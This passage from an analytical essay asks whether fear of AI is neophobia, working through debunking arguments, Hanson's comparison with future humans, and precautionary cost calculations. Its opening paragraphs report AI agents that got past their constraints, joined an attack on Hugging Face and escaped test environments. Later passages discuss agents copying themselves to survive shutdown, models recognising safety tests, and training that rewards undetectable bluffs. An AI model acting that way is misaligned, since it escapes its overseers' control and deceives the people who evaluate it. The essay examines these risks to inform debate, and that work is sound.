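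But the incident wasn't a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because people stopped the attack on Hugging Face. The UN panel uses a looser definition, under which people have lost control if they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The July incident comes much closer to meeting that definition, because OpenAI had tried to constrain the agents and failed. People who argue about whether AI has already escaped human control may be arguing about which definition to use.

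None of this gives the probability of an irreversible loss of control, and the panel doesn't estimate one. Moody counts three major incidents in which agents got out of their test environments. Even if each incident had a 50% chance of becoming irreversible, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three ended safely. Three recoveries therefore neither rule out a very high risk nor show that there was one. They are also weak evidence about future systems, which may be better at avoiding detection but may also face much better security.

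An irreversible loss of control would require things that the July agents haven't been shown to do. They would have to keep running after people tried to shut them down, for example by copying themselves to other computers. Bengio and colleagues reported that the models of the time couldn't reliably complete the steps this takes. The agents would probably also need a goal that lasted longer than a test. Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone within a few years is relying on a forecast about such abilities and goals, not on what happened in July.

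METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Researchers could test some of this by running similar agents in a sealed copy of the environment, giving some only solvable tasks and leaving the filters on for others. If agents with solvable tasks rarely joined an attack, that would support Tucker and colleagues' emphasis on how OpenAI set up the test. If many joined anyway, better test design wouldn't be enough, and the panel's worry about training would look more serious.

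## Does explaining why people are afraid show that they are wrong?

Critics who call the fear of AI neophobia base their argument on the people who are afraid. Even if they are right that so many of these people worry because AI is new, it is unclear what that shows about AI. Experiments on AI agents can help show how dangerous the agents are, whatever anyone feels about them.

### Causes and reasons

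The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who reportedly suffered from an agonising skin disease that someone has suggested caused his views on alienation. Even if it did, Kahane writes, that alone casts no doubt on the views, and rejecting them requires finding flaws in the reasons Marx gave.

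In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis named a common version of this mistake "Bulverism". A reader of *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes his line that "Bulverism tries to show that the other man has causes and not reasons". Lewis named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who heard his father say that two sides of a triangle together are longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he never needed to refute anybody, because he could assume that his opponents were wrong and then explain their error.

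Lewis compared this to a dispute about a bank balance. If a man believes he has a lot of money in the bank, studying his psychology won't show whether this is wishful thinking. Someone has to check his arithmetic. It is worth asking why he made a mistake only if there is one.

By Lewis's rule, critics should answer the argument about loss of control before they explain the fear. People who worry about AI can break the rule too, by calling sceptics "denialists". Richard Stevens objected in Mind Matters in January 2026 that using the word prejudices readers against the sceptics without addressing what they say.

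But Lewis's rule is too strict for most people, who can check a bank balance but not a forecast of what AI systems will do. They have to decide whose forecast to trust, and a forecaster's motives are relevant to that decision. Similarly, if an accountant gets a bonus whenever clients feel rich, a client has good reason to doubt the balance before checking it.

### When a cause undermines a belief

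A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unjustified because of what caused someone to hold it. Kahane thinks such arguments can work. If a person decides what to believe by flipping a coin, the belief is unjustified, because the coin would have landed the same way whether or not the belief was true. Kahane calls such a process "off track". A more realistic example is a doting mother who would admire anything her son did.

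The argument's two premises are that a certain process explains why someone holds the belief and that this process does not track the truth.

The first premise requires more than it seems to, because every belief has some irrelevant causes. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but this is no objection to relativity. The off-track process has to explain the belief completely, with evidence playing no part. The person may also have found good reasons later. If Marx's illness made him look for reasons, and he found good ones, those reasons could have sustained his belief.

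Even a successful debunking argument shows only that a person isn't justified in holding a belief. The belief may still be true, just as a belief formed by flipping a coin is sometimes true.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, considers a harder case, in which the off-track influence may affect nearly everything people could use to correct it. She argues that natural selection favoured whatever values helped our ancestors reproduce. If there are moral truths independent of what anyone values, then trusting those values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. An objector might say that people can steer by reflecting on their values. Street replies that they can test a value only against other values, which the same forces shaped. (She concludes that values don't depend on independent truths, not that most of them are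 wrong.)

Fear of uncontrollable AI is easier to correct, because it is mostly a prediction about machines. Someone who expects an agent to resist being shut down can test this by trying to shut one down. The results don't depend on whether the fear began as a dislike of new things.

### Whom the charge can reach

Suppose a man is frightened by the tabloid headline "Attack of the psycho chatbot", which Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* gives as an example of sensational coverage. He was also frightened of mobile phone masts and genetically modified tomatoes, and he can't say how a chatbot would escape human control. The charge of neophobia succeeds against him because he is afraid of AI for being new, would also have feared something new but harmless, and has no other grounds for his fear. His fear is unjustified even if AI turns out to be dangerous. But if he then learns that Hinton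 and Bengio are worried, he has at least one reason to worry too.

The first premise is doubtful for most people, since surveys have found little evidence that newness is the main cause of their fear of AI. The second premise isn't obviously true either. Rats' avoidance of new objects has some connection with danger if some of the objects are traps. A habit that produces many false alarms, like the one Shermer attributes to Lucy, detects danger poorly but still better than chance. However, an instinct that worked for rustling grass may be no use for judging software.

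Researchers' fears are much harder to debunk because they have given their reasons. If psychologists proved that Paul Christiano had been afraid of machines since childhood, training would still reward a chatbot for bluffs that its raters can't catch. A critic could say that his reasons are rationalisations, which Kahane accepts is possible, but someone who doesn't share his fear could still read the argument and find it convincing.

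People who can't judge the argument still have to decide how much to trust Christiano. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, describes a music contest where a man in the audience tells the person next to him that Aksel played better than Kirsten. The man turns out to be Aksel's father, so the listener can reasonably discount his opinion. But if he is also a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism, the listener can no longer assume that he is biased. Similarly, decades of work on neural networks should counteract any bias Hinton and Bengio might have because AI is new, though that work might give them other biases.

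Ballantyne says people should not conclude that a clever, well-informed opponent is biased just because they are sure that they are right and the opponent is wrong. Anyone could use that reasoning to dismiss every opponent. A critic makes this mistake if he is certain that AI is only a tool and therefore concludes that Hinton must be neophobic.

The charge can still undermine one argument for the fear. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude usually leaves open whether the attitude is justified, but defeats the argument that it must be justified because everybody has it. In the same way, if neophobia explained why half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, the fact that so many people are concerned would not be evidence that AI is dangerous.

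### Robin Hanson's comparison

The economist Robin Hanson makes a more careful debunking argument than the usual comparisons to the Luddites. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he says that human cultures have always changed, and that technological and economic change will probably become more than fifty times faster within the next century or so. Our human descendants will therefore have values very different from ours, and may be powerful enough to defeat us in any conflict. Yet people worry much more about AI with strange values than about humans with them, and Hanson says they can't explain much about why.

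He infers that something besides the danger is frightening them. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023), he attributes their fear partly to prejudice against "metal" minds and partly to "fear of change, inflamed by our ignorance". In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he says the best single explanation of disagreements about AI risk is that some people "other" AIs more, that is, they see AIs as "them" and humans as "us".

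Hanson's comparison of AI with future humans is a good method, because it tries to hold the danger constant and vary only what is supposed to be frightening about it. But it works only if the two dangers are similar. Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, points out that people who worry about AI think it more likely than future humans to kill everyone or overthrow governments. If they are right, their greater fear is reasonable. Someone who dislikes murder can fear Bob, who likes it, without being prejudiced against Bob for being different. Hanson argues that companies will train AI to fit into the human economy, and Carlsmith thinks he is too quick to conclude from this that it will have humanlike values. And if Hanson is right about our descendants, perhaps people should worry more about them rather than less about AI.

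### Explaining why people are calm

Debunking arguments work just as well against people who aren't afraid. Normalcy bias is a tendency to assume that life will go on as usual, even when there are signs of disaster. Hanson similarly says that most people stay calm about strange futures because of a simple faith: "That’s all science fiction; it can’t really happen." That faith would keep them calm whether or not the danger was real.

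Enthusiasm for novelty is the opposite of neophobia and no more reliable a guide to danger, since someone who loves every new gadget would love a dangerous one too. Money and careers can bias judgment in the same way. An engineer who has spent twenty years building AI has a strong motive to believe that the work is safe. Bengio says that wanting to think well of his work once kept him from worrying.

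*AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, goes further and treats every faction's claims as part of a contest over power and resources. This may describe the factions fairly, but if it were enough to discredit their claims, readers would have to reject all of them, including claims that contradict each other.

In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, Joshi describes beliefs that do a person almost no harm if they are wrong, but that other people judge the person by. Many ordinary people's opinions about AI fit this description, whichever side they take. A dentist who is wrong about whether AI will cause human extinction is no more likely to die than one who is right, but either may annoy her friends by disagreeing with them. Learning more might not help, since Joshi notes that political knowledge seems to make biased reasoning worse.

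These explanations don't automatically cancel out. *Bias Defended* argues that an unbiased believer is generally in a stronger position than a biased one to resist doubts raised by disagreement, so it matters who is actually biased, not just who has been accused of it. Among AI insiders, money probably pushes more people towards calm than towards alarm, because many more earn a living by building AI than by warning about it. That is a reason to discount an investor's reassurances a little more than a retired professor's warnings, but not to discount Narayanan and Kapoor's published argument that AI is a normal technology.

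Even if the two sides' biases cancelled out exactly, AI could still be dangerous and one side could still be more likely to be right, so we would still have to look at the evidence.

### What each mistake would cost

People leave a building when the fire alarm goes off, even though they know it is probably a false alarm, because leaving takes ten minutes and staying could kill them. It can be rational to act on a fear that is probably mistaken when ignoring a real danger would be far worse than taking an unnecessary precaution.

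Some invented figures show how this applies to AI. Suppose that delaying the most powerful systems by a year would lead to 2 million deaths, because new medicines would arrive later, and that losing control of AI would kill all 8 billion people. If the delay were certain to prevent the disaster, it would on average prevent more deaths than it caused whenever the chance of disaster was above 0.025% (2 million divided by 8 billion). If the delay removed only a tenth of the risk, the chance would have to be above 0.25%. The table shows the chance of disaster at which a delay would prevent as many deaths as it caused.

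| Share of the risk removed | If the delay costs 2 million lives | If it costs 20 million lives |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.025% | 0.25% |
| One tenth | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| One hundredth | 2.5% | 25% |

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, and the AI experts put it at 3%. If a delay removed a tenth of the risk but caused 2 million deaths, both groups should favour it. If it caused 20 million deaths, only the experts should. So two people can disagree about the danger and agree about what to do, or the reverse.

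The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he objects that the precautionary principle in its strongest form "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he likewise argues that precautions create dangers of their own.

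Delaying AI could let a less careful developer take the lead. It could also postpone protection against other disasters. Suppose there were a 0.1% chance each year of a pandemic that killed everyone, and advanced AI would prevent it. A year's delay would then lead to 8 million deaths on average. Aiming only to avoid the worst possible outcome would not help someone decide whether to delay, because extinction would be possible either way.

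Sunstein's objection refutes the slogan, but it doesn't necessarily refute a calculation that includes the losses from delay. He also accepts some precautions. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he says it makes sense to spend money on preventing "a small chance of complete disaster", as governments do with terrorism. According to a critical review in the magazine *America*, *Laws of Fear* proposes an "anti-catastrophe principle" that limits precaution to potential catastrophes. Loss of control of AI would qualify if there is a realistic chance that it would kill billions of people.

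Hanson worries about delay for a different reason. He thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming, and that if they stop this change they may stop the next one too, until progress ends. One delay might do little harm, but a habit of delaying everything would do a great deal. The calculation doesn't justify such a habit, because most technologies, such as electric light, could not kill billions of people.

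Another objection is that tiny probabilities of vast harm could justify anything. *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), the transcript of a debate speech, compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, a comparison Bengio has tried to answer. If only people alive today count, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means eight expected deaths, which wouldn't justify shutting down an industry. But if a quadrillion possible future people also count, the same chance means a million expected deaths. By that reasoning, a stranger with a wild enough story could demand almost any sacrifice.

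Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution to this problem. It doesn't arise if the risk from AI is anywhere near 1%, but anyone can make up that figure, and multiplying it by eight billion people adds no evidence for it.

### Newness as a reason for caution

Some people once feared that particle accelerators would destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been hitting the atmosphere with even more energy for billions of years. Such collisions therefore had a long safety record even though the accelerators were new, whereas there is no such record for machines more capable than people.

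The lack of a safety record is a good reason for caution. If 100 people take a new drug and none die, the true death rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. If 100,000 people take it and none die, the rate is probably below 0.003%. A doctor can therefore be warier of a new drug than of an old one without disliking novelty. Similarly, the newness of AI might both cause someone's fear and be part of a good reason for it. If so, discovering the cause would not show that the fear is unjustified.

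Unlike a phobia, this kind of caution eases as the safety record grows, though a cautious person demands a longer record when the worst possible outcome is more severe. Some of Wallace and Barnett's rats, by contrast, stayed wary of an object that had done nothing to them. *Precautions & nature* (Sunstein, 2008) describes the idea behind the precautionary principle as "Until safety is established, be cautious". Anyone who follows that advice should be able to say what would establish safety.

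Some people who fear AI may struggle to name evidence that would reassure them. They say that the harmlessness of one model is weak evidence about a more powerful one, and that a model which passes a safety test may have recognised the test. Both points are reasonable, but together they could become an excuse for never being reassured. A worried researcher should be able to name some result that would lessen the worry, such as a method that reliably finds deceptive goals that other researchers have secretly trained into a model.

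Critics can also reply that every useful technology once lacked a safety record. Nobody could have built one for anaesthetics or railways without using them, so a rule requiring a record first would have banned both. That is a good argument against banning things just because they are new. But people can build a record carefully, as they do in drug trials, which start with a few dozen volunteers and stop if something goes wrong.

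Developers can run trials on AI systems that are too weak to escape, and the results should count as evidence. But if a system might be able to escape, the trial itself exposes everyone to the danger.
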